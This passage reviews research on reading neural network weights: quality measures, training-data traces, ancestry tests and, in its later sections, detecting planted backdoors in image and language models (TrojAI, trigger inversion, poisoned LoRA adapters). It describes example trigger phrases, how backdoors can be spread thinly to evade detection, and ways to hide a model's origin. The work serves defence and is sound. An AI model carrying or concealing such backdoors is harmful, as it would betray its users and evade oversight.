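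The base model is not necessary. The learned reference starts from the average of the labelled models in the tree, and starting from the base model's weights instead makes little difference. The analyst does need to know which models belong to the same tree. A standard clustering method sorted 2,988 vision transformers into their three trees without a mistake, but other collections may be harder to sort. When Shin and colleagues replaced 5% of each tree's training models with models from other trees, accuracy fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points.

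Shin and colleagues also tested LoRA adapters for Stable Diffusion, an image generator. An adapter is already a weight difference, so there is no base model to subtract, but a learned reference still helped slightly. In the larger of two collections, the probe identified the class an adapter was trained on 99.0% of the time, and 98.5% of the time for classes that hadn't been used to fit the probe. They haven't tested language models, but consider that the most promising next step.

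### Behaviour or a fingerprint of training

The training classes in these experiments are facts about a model's history, so it doesn't matter if a predictor relies on traces of training, but it does matter for test accuracy, which is a behavioural property. In the Small CNN Zoo, the training settings alone predict accuracy with an R² of 0.92 to 0.94. Since weights carry traces of the settings, a predictor could explain most of the variation in accuracy by inferring the settings from the weights and the accuracy from the settings. Predictions from weights are more accurate than predictions from settings, but the improvement could come from signs such as how far the biases have moved, rather than from information about what the network computes.

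A more direct test is to break a network while preserving its statistics. Unterthiner and colleagues shuffled the individual weights, and separately the biases, within each of the three convolutional layers. This would ruin most working networks, but it changed the accuracy predicted from the raw weights of CIFAR-10 networks by an average of only 1.3 percentage points. Shuffling the last layer as well changed it by 6.7 points. Many of these networks were already near chance, which keeps the average low, but if the predictions had reflected what the networks compute, they should still have changed much more.

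Atkinson ran a similar test on the class predictor, reordering the neurons in a layer without reordering their connections to match. The predictor's accuracy fell as more layers were scrambled, but it stayed well above chance. The predictor evidently used some information about how the weights fit together, along with some simpler statistics. Every network in that experiment was trained the same way, so a uniform training method doesn't prevent a predictor from using shortcuts.

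Training networks from the same random seed, the number that determines their random starting weights, can create another shortcut. According to Schürholt and colleagues, the networks in the Small CNN Zoo share one seed, so those with the same initialisation method start from similar weights. A linear formula based on the raw weights identified the method 91% to 96% of the time, but only 38% of the time in a collection of MNIST networks with randomly drawn seeds. For predicting test accuracy in that collection, the formula's R² was below zero, which is worse than guessing the average, while the learned code reached 0.86.

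Using several seeds for each combination of settings causes a different problem. Networks that differ only in their seed can be near-duplicates, and if some are in the training set and others in the test set, the predictor can do well by recognising them. Unterthiner and colleagues suspect that this inflated the results of an earlier study by other researchers, so they used each combination only once.

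A predictor that relies on a fingerprint can still work well for networks trained honestly in familiar ways, but someone could deliberately make its predictions wrong by rescaling the neurons.

### Networks from outside the collection

Predictors do worse on networks from other collections, as expected if they rely on traces of particular training methods. Unterthiner and colleagues applied each of their four predictors to networks trained on the other three datasets. Kendall's τ was 0.85 to 0.93 within a collection and 0.60 to 0.80 between collections, so even the worst transfer ordered about 80% of pairs correctly. The predicted accuracies were often far off, which is unsurprising because the collections cover different ranges. The CIFAR-10 predictor, for example, was trained on networks with at most 56% accuracy, while most of the MNIST networks exceed 60%.

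Changing the architecture hurt the predictions more. Unterthiner and colleagues tested a predictor that used only last-layer statistics on 216 larger networks (ResNets) trained on CIFAR-10 in colour. For three network widths, τ was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32. The predictions matched training accuracy slightly better than test accuracy. The two are almost equal in the Small CNN Zoo, so the predictor could not learn the gap between them. That gap shows how much a network has overfitted, which is often what people want to know.

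Schürholt and colleagues tried to predict this difference on unfamiliar collections. With their learned codes, τ was 0.35 to 0.56 within a collection but averaged only 0.13 between collections, where the best of the twelve transfers reached 0.39.

Atkinson tested a smaller change by taking the class predictor, trained on networks that each recognise one class, and applying it to networks that recognise two. Its top two predictions included at least one of the two classes 28.8% of the time, compared with 0.4% for guessing, but included both only 1.4% of the time.

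A larger and more varied collection of networks might help, but the number required is a problem. Atkinson also trained tiny recurrent networks with 5,000 parameters to accept either any string of a's or only strings with an even number of them. A predictor learned to tell the two kinds of network apart, but even for this simple behavioural property it needed more than 100,000 example networks to do it well. Nobody can train that many large language models. Fine-tuned copies of a popular base model are the nearest substitute, but they are all closely related.

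The predictors are also large compared with the networks they read. Atkinson's class predictor has 400 million parameters and reads the 400,000 retrained weights in each network, out of 1.2 million in total. Atkinson noted in 2024 that every study so far had applied a medium-sized model to a small one. Han and colleagues still listed scaling to large models as an open question in 2026.

The other obstacle is getting labels. Accuracy is easy to measure and training settings are easy to record, but researchers usually have to create labelled examples of a hidden behaviour by planting it in networks. A predictor trained on those examples may learn to recognise the method of planting and miss the same behaviour when it arises another way.

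## Measurements on published models: quality, training data and ancestry

Some researchers have studied the weights of published models rather than training their own collections of networks. They looked for signs of how well each model's training went, what data it was trained on and which earlier model it started from.

### Eigenvalues as a measure of training

Charles Martin, a consultant, and the statistician Michael Mahoney proposed judging a layer by the distribution of its singular values. Their program WeightWatcher takes a layer's N × M weight matrix W and calculates the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW/N, which are the squared singular values divided by N. Before training, W contains independent random numbers, and random matrix theory predicts that almost all the eigenvalues lie in a range with sharp edges. For a large square matrix whose entries have variance 1, the range is 0 to 4. Training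 introduces correlations between the entries, which push some eigenvalues far beyond the upper edge. In most well-trained layers, the large eigenvalues form a tail that roughly follows a power law:

density of eigenvalues ∝ 1/λ^α

When λ grows tenfold, the density falls by a factor of 100 if α is 2 and by a factor of 10,000 if α is 4. A small α therefore means a heavy tail, with many large eigenvalues.

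To fit α, the program has to decide where the tail starts. For a tail of n eigenvalues starting at λ_min, the standard maximum likelihood estimate is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min)

Suppose the five largest eigenvalues of a tiny layer are 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 4. If the tail starts at 1, the logarithms add up to 2.67 and α is 2.9. If it starts at 1.5, only three eigenvalues remain and α is 3.4. WeightWatcher tries the possible starting points and keeps the one with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the fitted and actual cumulative distributions. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of eigenvalues, but the best starting point can still be unclear. *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025) shows a layer of the image classifier VGG19 for which two quite different starting points give almost equally good fits.

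Martin and Hinrichs regard α = 2 as ideal and associate lower values with overfitting. They report that 80% to 90% of the layers in large, well-trained networks have α between 2 and 6. Above 6, the tail contains too few eigenvalues for a meaningful fit. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) treats a layer with α above 4 as under-trained, while *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) puts the limit at about 5 or 6. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) calls these warning ranges heuristic.

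Calculating α requires only the weights, not data or a reference model. Multiplying a whole weight matrix by a constant doesn't change α, but rescaling individual ReLU neurons can change it without changing the network's function. At best, α indicates how training went for a network trained in the ordinary way.

### The survey of published models

*Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (2020, published in Nature Communications in 2021) was the largest early test. Martin, Peng and Mahoney compared measurements on the weights of hundreds of published image and language models with the accuracy that the developers had reported. Besides α, they used the logarithm of each layer's largest eigenvalue, which measures the matrix's scale, and "weighted alpha", the product of α and that logarithm. They averaged each measure over a model's layers.

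These measures ranked models well within a single series of image classifiers. For 19 ResNets, weighted alpha put about 95% of pairs in the right order, compared with about 90% for the largest eigenvalue alone. For six VGG models, the two measures ranked the models equally well, and the largest eigenvalue gave the closer linear fit. Much of the success in these series therefore doesn't depend on the shape of the tail.

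The shape mattered more in a comparison of two OpenAI language models, GPT and GPT-2 small. They have the same number of layers, but GPT-2 small had more and better training data. Weighted alpha, which should be lower for the better model, was 7.0 for GPT and 9.6 for GPT-2 small, because a set of layers with abnormally small eigenvalues lowered GPT's score. Plain α ranked the two models correctly. It rose as high as 12 in some layers of GPT but stayed at or below 6 throughout GPT-2 small. It was much less informative among the larger GPT-2 models, with averages of 3.82, 3.97 and 3.81 in order of increasing size.

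The survey's overall summary is weaker evidence than its size suggests. It covers 108 of more than 400 models, because Martin and colleagues left out architectures with fewer than five models and those for which a measure's correlation with test error had the wrong sign. The second exclusion removes the cases where the measure failed. The summary table also lists average R² values of about 3.9, although R² can't exceed 1. Martin and colleagues recommend caution when comparing very different architectures.

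### A theory of the exponent

Martin and Hinrichs later tried to derive these measures from statistical mechanics. They treat a trained layer as a "teacher" and consider all the "student" layers whose eigenvalues have the same kind of distribution. They define a layer's quality as the average overlap between the students and the teacher. After several approximations, this quality depends only on the eigenvalues in the tail, and α and weighted alpha are special cases of it.

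The derivation gives a second condition for an ideal layer: the eigenvalues in the tail, suitably normalised, must multiply to 1, as 4, 1 and 0.25 do. Checking this condition doesn't require fitting a power law, so it provides a separate check on α. Martin and Hinrichs report that the two conditions agree best when α is close to 2, both in a small three-layer network and in large published models.

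Both measurements use the same eigenvalues, so their agreement doesn't establish that either one predicts accuracy. The theory also takes the shape of the spectrum as an input instead of deriving it from training, and it treats layers as independent, which they are not. One argument for a boundary at α = 2 contains an error. For this density, the variance is already infinite at α = 3 and the mean diverges at α = 2, but Martin and Hinrichs write that the variance of a power law becomes infinite below 2.

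### Correlations that reverse

*Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) describes a more practical problem. The method's two developers took about 150 image classifiers from a contest on predicting the accuracy of neural networks and grouped them by depth. Within each group, better networks had smaller values of α, as expected. But when the developers pooled the 54 networks trained on house numbers, better networks had larger values.

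This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose two shallow networks have α values of 2.5 and 3 and accuracies of 82% and 80%, while two deep ones have α values of 3.5 and 4 and accuracies of 92% and 90%. At each depth, the network with the smaller α is more accurate, but overall accuracy rises with α. The largest eigenvalue fell as quality rose across the pooled house-number networks, as standard theory predicts, but it rose with quality within groups. Weighted alpha gave a consistent trend, probably because the errors of its two parts cancelled. Someone with one unfamiliar model may not know which group to compare it with, or may have no such group.

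Training settings can cause similar reversals. In *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022) trained 360 transformers to translate German into English, varying the amount of data, the learning rate, the width and the depth. Among the best-tuned models for each amount of data, those with heavier tails translated better. This relationship could reverse among badly tuned models, and including models trained with very high learning rates reversed the trend for the whole collection.

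Yang and colleagues reply that the theory is meant for well-trained models. That limit is reasonable for a theory, but it makes the theory less useful as a test of quality, because the user wants to find out whether the model was well trained. Their study does support the tail measures over the older measures of matrix size, which mostly followed the gap between training and test performance and often ranked the models in the wrong order for test performance itself.

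Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, found that the ratio of a layer's rows to its columns also biases the estimate of α, so two equally well-trained layers of different shapes may get different values. They correct for this by measuring smaller blocks from each matrix, all with the same proportions. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) reports a counterexample that is harder to correct for. Replacing layer normalisation in a language model with a different function raised the share of layers with α below 6 from 63.6% to 92.2%, but it also raised the model's validation loss by 27.9%.

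The most damaging evidence comes from *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026), which Mahoney co-authored. The study repeated the measurements on the image classifiers distributed with the software library PyTorch, using both the old weight files from the original survey and the files available in May 2026. The table gives each measure's Spearman correlation with test accuracy, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1. A good measure should have a correlation close to −1, since lower values of the measure are supposed to mean better models.

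| Collection | Weighted alpha | α | New last-layer measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights (VGG, ResNet, DenseNet) | −0.87 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| May 2026, convolutional networks without dropout | 0.53 | 0.58 | −0.71 |
| May 2026, networks with dropout | −0.45 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| May 2026, vision transformers | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.14 |

Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off neurons. The first two rows cover different sets of models, but the ResNets appear in both, and for them the correlation of weighted alpha went from −1.00 to −0.20. Wilson and colleagues suggest that developers have since tuned these models so heavily that the old relationship no longer holds, which would mean that weighted alpha mostly reflects how models are trained.

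The new measure in the last column uses only the final layer. In its simplest form, it is a constant plus half the logarithm of the ratio between the arithmetic and geometric means of the eigenvalues. Eigenvalues of 4 and 1 have means of 2.5 and 2, so the second term is ½ ln 1.25 = 0.11, compared with 0 for two equal eigenvalues. A more even spectrum gives a lower score, which is better. Wilson and colleagues also tested a related version on two series of language models and found correlations of −0.66 for Pythia and −0.77 for Qwen3.5. Each series had only six models, too few for even −0.77 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Larger models in a series usually perform better, so the parameter count might predict accuracy just as well.

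The same measure closely tracked test error as individual models trained, with correlations above 0.9. For the image classifiers, however, this required setting a constant based on when test error was lowest, which can't be known without test data.

Accuracy looked much easier to predict in the controlled collections of Unterthiner and colleagues, where every network had the same architecture. Published models differ in size, data and training method all at once. WeightWatcher can reasonably help a developer compare versions of a single model or find a layer that has hardly learned anything, but it can't certify the quality of an unfamiliar model.

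### Tokens that training hardly touched

Some facts about training data are easier to read from the weights, because the data directly affect particular weights. Apart from weight decay, which shrinks all the weights, training changes a token's row in the embedding matrix only when the token appears in the text. The row of a token that never appears therefore stays close to its random starting values or shrinks towards zero.

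The output matrix behaves differently, because every token competes to be the next one. Each training step changes the row of token t by

−η(pₜ − cₜ)h

where η is the learning rate, pₜ is the probability the model gave the token, h is the model's final vector, and cₜ is 1 if t was the correct token and 0 otherwise. For a token that is never correct, cₜ is always 0, so every step pushes its row away from h. All such tokens get nearly the same series of pushes, and their rows end up resembling each other.

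Tokens like this exist because developers often build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that has its own token in GPT-2's vocabulary. Users found that models with this vocabulary behaved erratically when asked to repeat it.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used these traces to search for under-trained tokens automatically. Depending on the architecture, they looked for input rows with a small norm or output rows that resembled those of tokens known to be unused. They then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% or so of its vocabulary, and counted a token as confirmed if the model almost never produced it. They typically confirmed 5% to 50% of the tokens they tested, or 0.1% to 1% of the whole vocabulary. The confirmation rates varied widely partly because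 they tested a fixed share of each vocabulary, however many under-trained tokens it contained. The search is static and needs no reference model, but confirming the results requires running the suspect model.

The same rows can also give hints about the training text. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two language models called gpt-oss without disclosing their training data. Lennart Finke examined their embeddings in the blog post *What GPT-oss Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data* (2025). More than 900 tokens, including reserved tokens and bytes that don't occur in valid text, had embeddings with very small norms, so they probably never appeared in training. Some of the largest norms among tokens with non-English characters belonged to Chinese phrases advertising pornography and gambling.

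A large norm is weaker evidence than a small one, because it can have causes other than frequent use. Finke therefore tested whether other OpenAI models could explain these phrases. Some could, which suggests that the phrases had appeared in training text. Finke suspected that some of the text came from GitHub, a site for sharing code, where lists of spam phrases are common. The weights narrowed a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens to a short list worth investigating, but they didn't establish where the text came from.

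### Recovering examples from a small classifier

Haim, Vardi and colleagues went much further with small networks in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022), recovering recognisable training images. They used a theorem about ReLU classifiers with two classes. If training continues long enough after the network has classified every example correctly, the weights θ approach a direction that satisfies

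θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ is its label (1 or −1), and ∇f(xᵢ) lists how much each weight affects the network's output on that example. The coefficient λᵢ is zero except for the examples closest to the boundary between the classes, because the network is already confident about the others and they no longer contribute to training.

In a linear classifier, ∇f(xᵢ) is xᵢ, so the weights are a single weighted sum of the training examples, and the individual examples cannot be recovered from it. A network with many hidden neurons provides many different sums, because each neuron is active on a different subset of the images. Haim and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on 500 small colour images, labelled as animals or vehicles. The formula gives about 4 million equations, one for each weight, and the unknown images and coefficients contain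 about 1.5 million numbers. The researchers started from random noise and adjusted a set of candidate images until the two sides of the formula nearly matched. Many of the results were clearly recognisable as training images.

The attack uses no training data or reference model, but it isn't static analysis by the definition used here, because calculating ∇f requires running the network on every candidate. It recovers only examples near the boundary. It also depends on the training set being small relative to the network and on training continuing long after the network fits its examples. Large language models don't normally meet either condition.

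### Data behind a fine-tuned model

For language models, researchers have settled for finding text similar to the training data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the analyst has both a fine-tuned model and its base model. The difference between the two models' weights shows the direction in which fine-tuning moved them. For each document in a large public collection, the analyst can calculate the direction in which training on it would move the weights, and then select documents that together match the observed change.

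Morris and colleagues judged the selection by training a new model on it. On a news classification task, the new model reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for a model trained on randomly chosen documents and 88% for one trained on the real data. The method can therefore find useful substitutes even if the collection contains none of the original examples, but it can't prove that any particular document was in the training set. Besides the weights, it needs a reference model, a suitable collection of text and permission to run the models.

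The number of training examples is easier to estimate than their content. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024), Salama, Kahana and colleagues estimated how many images an image generator's adapter was trained on. An adapter's norm and singular values vary with this number, so the researchers compared its singular values with those of adapters trained on known numbers of images. For adapters trained on one to six images, the average error was 0.36 images. This is static analysis, but it requires labelled adapters made in the same way (level 3). The norm also depends on the learning rate and the length of training, so the estimate could easily be wrong for an adapter made with unusual settings.

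### Testing whether two models are related

Of the facts about a model's history, shared ancestry leaves the strongest trace in the weights. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For two independent random vectors with n entries, it is typically about 1/√n. Two unrelated 768 × 768 weight matrices, with 589,824 entries each, therefore usually have a similarity of around 0.001. Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model so little that its similarity to its base model stays close to 1.

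Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can destroy this similarity by reordering its neurons. *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gets around this with a fingerprint built from products that the symmetries leave unchanged. These products combine a transformer's attention and MLP matrices with the embeddings of selected tokens. Comparing two models this way still requires them to have comparable dimensions and tokens that can be matched.

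*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that two models, A and B, started from separate random weights. An analyst makes 99 copies of A, each with its neurons in a different random order, and measures how similar A and each copy are to B. If the null hypothesis is true, A's original order is as likely as any other to match B best, so A has only a 1 in 100 chance of being more similar to B than all the copies are. If A is more similar than all the copies, the p-value is 0.01. More copies allow smaller p-values.

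The test is valid whatever data the models were trained on, so two models trained on the same text still count as independent if their random starting points were separate. It assumes that training treats all neurons in a layer alike, as the usual methods do. The researchers applied their tests to all 210 pairs of 21 published models and correctly identified every related pair, even where one model had been trained much further.

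This version of the test fails if someone has shuffled one model's neurons, because A's order is then as arbitrary as that of the copies. A second test therefore matches the neurons of the two models. Each neuron in a gated MLP has weights in both the gate matrix and the up-projection matrix, so the test does the matching once with each matrix. The two matchings agree if the models are related, but should agree only by chance if they are independent.

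The second test doesn't give exact p-values, but in practice it reliably separated related from independent models. It also worked on parts of models. For example, it identified which parts of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had kept when making the smaller Llama 3.2-3B, and it still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. Both tests compare pairs of models, so they require a reference model. Some of the similarity measures use activations as well as weights, so not all of this work is static analysis.

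### Family trees

A public site may hold thousands of related models whose origins are missing or wrongly recorded. Distances between their weights can help to show how they are related. Suppose B is fine-tuned from A, and C from B, and each round of fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance of 1. If the two moves are unrelated, they will usually be roughly at right angles, because the space has millions of dimensions, and A and C will be about 1.4 apart. Linking the closest pairs therefore puts B between A and C.

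Distance doesn't show which model came first. The same three distances would also fit if C were the original, or if A and C were both fine-tuned from B. To find the direction, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024, *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*) used kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a matrix contains many extreme values. They observed that extreme weights become more common during general training and less common during fine-tuning. If the analyst knows which kind of training connects two models, kurtosis suggests which one is the parent. An algorithm then finds the tree that best fits all the distances and directions. The method recovered relationships among published Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion models. It would be less suitable for merged models, whose weights are averages of several parents' weights, because a tree allows each model only one parent.

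### The dispute over Pangu

In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of basing its language model Pangu Pro MoE on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. HonestAGI measured the standard deviation of the query, key, value and output matrices in every layer, which gives a curve across the layers for each type of matrix. The curves of the two models had an average correlation of 0.927, which HonestAGI considered far too high for independent models. It also pointed to similar patterns in the attention biases and normalisation weights.

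Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation. It said it had developed Pangu itself and trained it on Huawei's Ascend chips, rather than continuing to train another company's model, though it acknowledged using some open-source code under the relevant licences. A reply on HonestAGI's GitHub page challenged the method by applying the same calculation to other models. It reported correlations of about 0.85 for pairs such as Baichuan2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B, which come from different companies.

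The reply raises a serious objection. Each curve contains only a few dozen numbers, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so two smooth curves can correlate strongly because the models have similar architectures and training methods. HonestAGI's value of 0.927 was higher than those in the reply, but nobody can turn it into a probability without knowing how much the correlation varies among independent models. It therefore doesn't settle whether the accusation against Huawei is true. The statistic also discards nearly all the evidence, because reducing a matrix with millions of entries to its standard deviation removes the coincidences between individual weights that make ancestry tests so powerful.

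### Why ancestry is easier to read than behaviour

A matching pattern in two models, such as thousands of closely similar neurons in the same order, is strong evidence of common origin even if nobody knows what the pattern does. An analyst can also use reordered copies to estimate how similar the models would look by chance. There is no equivalent way to calculate how a model's weights would look if it had no backdoor.

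Further training also does little to erase the signs of a model's ancestry. The random starting weights contain millions of arbitrary numbers, and nothing about training on new text would change most of them in a coordinated way. The weight change that produces a new behaviour can be tiny compared with these starting values. Fine-tuning might make a model respond to one secret phrase while changing its weights less than harmless fine-tuning would, and the model would look just as closely related to its parent in both cases.

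Ancestry is limited evidence about behaviour. A developer can train a new model from scratch on another model's outputs (distillation). The new model may copy much of the old one's behaviour, including its faults, but an ancestry test should find the two independent because they share no starting weights. A harmless model and a sabotaged one may also have the same parent. The test can still identify a suspect model's parent, which an investigator can use as a reference by subtracting its weights from the suspect's.

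## Tests with planted backdoors

Investigators who know a suspect model's parent still have to find out whether later changes added a backdoor. Researchers can measure how well a method does this by planting backdoors themselves, because they then know which models have one and what triggers it.

### The TrojAI programme

In 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started TrojAI, the largest test of this kind. The programme's final report is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026). In TrojAI's scenario, an organisation has acquired a finished model from someone else and can't check the training data.

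A team led by NIST, the US standards institute, built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny malware detectors to language models with 9 billion parameters. In one type of image backdoor, a coloured polygon on a traffic sign made the classifier mistake the sign for a different one. Some polygons worked only on one kind of sign, or only in one position. In a later round with language models, a trigger phrase made the model answer the user's question correctly and then advertise an invented product.

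Each round covered one kind of task. Teams developed their detectors on labelled models, then submitted them as programs to NIST, which ran them on hidden models without an internet connection, so nobody could look for triggers by studying the test models by hand. But teams could resubmit after seeing their scores, so the best results may slightly overstate how well the detectors work.

### Detecting backdoors from weight statistics

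A team from the International Computer Science Institute summarised each layer's weights with statistics such as the mean, variance, kurtosis, norms, rank and largest singular values, sometimes separately for each channel of a convolutional layer. It then trained a classifier based on decision trees to tell clean models from backdoored ones. This is static analysis with labelled models (level 3), much like the method Unterthiner and colleagues used to predict accuracy. The team included Michael Mahoney, who co-developed the eigenvalue measures from the previous section.

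The table gives the AUC for seven rounds. The file sizes are averages, calculated from the total size of each round's models.

| Round | Task | Average file size | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware detection (PDF files) | 0.2 MB | 0.99 |
| 13 | Object detection in images | 295 MB | 0.75 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.3 MB | 0.99 |
| 15 | Answering questions about a text | 572 MB | 0.95 |
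| 16 | Reinforcement learning, varied settings | 69 MB | 0.95 |
| 17 | Malware detection (Android apps) | 8 MB | 0.99 |
| 18 | Malware detection (network traffic) | 61 MB | 0.72 |

The detector also gave each model a probability of having a backdoor. In round 18, these probabilities had a cross-entropy, an error score that penalizes confident mistakes, of 0.97. Answering 50% for every model would have scored better, at 0.69. The detector still ranked models better than chance, but it sometimes gave a very high probability to the wrong answer.

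Model size can't fully explain the differences in AUC. All the rounds with an AUC of 0.99 had small models, but the question-answering models were the largest in the table and still gave 0.95. Round 13 was probably harder because it combined several architectures and datasets, so the classifier had to distinguish the effects of a backdoor from all the other differences between models.

### Linear classifiers and reference models

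Reese and colleagues also describe a simpler detector that takes individual weights as input. It subtracts the weights of a reference model, rescales each tensor and selects the 25 tensors that individually best separate clean from backdoored models. From these it keeps the 1,000 most informative weights. Logistic regression then gives each weight a coefficient, and the weighted sum determines the model's score.

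| Round | AUC with a reference model | AUC without one | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (object detection) | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 11 (image classification) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 13 (object detection) | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 14 (reinforcement learning) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 (question answering) | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 16 (reinforcement learning) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

A weighted sum of 1,000 numbers works surprisingly well. The result for round 15 suggests why large models can sometimes be easy to check for backdoors. The testers had fine-tuned many of the later models from published ones, so a given weight had nearly the same role in every model, as in the model trees described earlier.

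Models trained from different random starting weights don't have this advantage. On a set of digit classifiers of this kind, the linear method had an AUC of 0.54, and on a set of vision transformers trained to recognise traffic signs it had 0.44, which is no better than guessing. Sorting the values within each tensor before comparing them raised these figures to 0.87 and 0.90. Sorting made the results worse for fine-tuned models, lowering the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one group of ResNets, because it discarded each weight's position in the tensor.

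The researchers also tested whether the linear method recognises triggers it hasn't seen. They trained 400 small classifiers of clothing images, with either a checkerboard or a watermark as the trigger. A detector trained on one trigger reached an AUC of up to 0.99 on the other. That is encouraging, but both triggers are fixed visual patterns and the networks had only three or five layers.

### Backdoors in the final layer

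In an image classifier, some of the evidence of a backdoor is in the final layer. This layer gives class t the score wₜ·f + bₜ, where f is the list of features from the earlier layers, wₜ is the class's row of weights and bₜ is its bias. Suppose the correct class normally leads the attacker's target class by 5, and the trigger adds 1 to each of ten features. If the biases stay the same, the target's weights on those ten features must exceed the correct class's by more than 0.5 on average. The features usually come from ReLU and can't be negative, so the target's row tends to have large positive weights. A TrojAI team at the University of California, San Diego, therefore summed each row and used a standard outlier test to see whether one sum stood out.

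Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, found that this doesn't always happen. In some models the backdoor mostly raised the bias, and in others it changed the shape of the weights' distribution but hardly moved the average. Their program, DFBScanner, combines several such signs and takes about a millisecond per model. On a collection with more than 5,000 backdoored image classifiers, covering 12 architectures and 20 types of trigger, it caught 97.17% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0.95% of the clean ones.

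A false alarm rate of 0.95% is low enough for screening, though if one model in a thousand had a backdoor, there would still be about ten false alarms for each backdoored model caught. The method relies on the backdoor favouring a particular class. A language model's final layer has a row for each token rather than each class, and a backdoor that makes the model insert advertisements or write insecure code needn't favour any single token.

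### Model size and the search for triggers

Reese and colleagues found that weight statistics worked less well as models got larger, with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. One likely reason is that a large network can spread a backdoor over more weights. If the trigger activates n neurons, each with value 1, and the backdoor has to raise the input of a neuron in the next layer by 1, each of the n weights needs to change by only 1/n. Weights in a layer with n inputs typically start with a size of around 1/√n, so the change is about 32% of a typical weight if n is 10, but only 3% if n is 1,000.

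A large network with an easy task also has many weights that its main task hardly needs, so a backdoor can use them without disturbing anything else. Huster and colleagues trained linear classifiers on reference-subtracted weights in 2024. According to Khilar, they thought weight analysis might be unable to detect a backdoor in a model with enough spare capacity.

Labelled networks are scarce for backdoor detectors, as they are for other predictors that read weights. The shortage is worse for large models, because a detector has more weights and statistics to choose from. The first TrojAI round, on image classifiers, supplied 1,000 labelled models, while the first language model round supplied 12. Reese and colleagues advise caution about the effect of model size because of this shortage and because architectures differ in how clearly a backdoor shows in them.

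On larger models, the most successful approach in TrojAI was trigger inversion, which requires running the suspect model. The program starts with an arbitrary pattern, adds it to ordinary inputs and uses gradients to change the pattern until the model gives a chosen wrong answer. If a small pattern causes that answer on most inputs, the model probably has a backdoor. In round 13, the best program of this type had an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.75 for weight statistics and about 0.5 for the linear classifier.

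Trigger inversion has an advantage on large models because it tests what the weights do together. Even if a backdoor consists of thousands of tiny changes, their combined effect on the output must be large for the backdoor to work. Trigger inversion also examines each model separately, so it depends much less on comparison with other models' normal weights.

Two teams reached an AUC of 1.00 in the first language model round. A program called BAIT did this by searching for the backdoor's response instead of its trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence assigns a very high probability to each next word once the sentence has begun, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word and looks for a continuation that the model predicts with unusual confidence. But the round had only 12 test models, and they had memorised their backdoors so thoroughly that they were easy to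 detect. One of them, given the word "mercury", completed its trigger phrase, "mercury laboratory thermometer".

Running the suspect model is slower and isn't always better. In six of the seven rounds in the first table, weight statistics took less than 50 minutes in total for all the models. Older trigger inversion programs needed about 50 hours for a single object detector, although a newer one took a few hundred seconds. In the last malware round, trigger inversion had an AUC of 0.71, about the same as weight statistics. One TrojAI team suggested using weight analysis to screen models quickly and then searching for triggers in the suspicious ones. An actual trigger is also much better evidence than a suspicion score, since anyone can test it on the model.

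### Poisoned adapters

LoRA adapters avoid some of the problems of large models because the file contains only the change to the weights. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, expected a backdoor to stand out in this change, because a simple rule such as "if the trigger appears, write HACKED" might put most of the change into one direction.

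They calculated five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one late layer: the largest singular value, the norm, the largest singular value's share of the total, the entropy of the singular values, and the kurtosis of the entries. The share and the entropy both measure how concentrated the change is. A concentrated change with singular values of 8, 1 and 1 has a share of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.64, while a more even one with values of 4, 3 and 3 has a share of 0.4 and an entropy of 1.09.

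Logistic regression on these 20 numbers correctly classified all 100 test adapters, 50 clean and 50 poisoned, for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. No single statistic was best for all three. Kurtosis had an average AUC of 0.98 for the Llama adapters but only 0.79 for the Gemma adapters. Each base model therefore needed its own detector, trained on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters.

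The test adapters came from new training runs but had the same two kinds of trigger as the training set, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". A user therefore can't infer from the perfect score whether the detector would catch a different attack. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues list other attack strategies and less similar adapters as future work.

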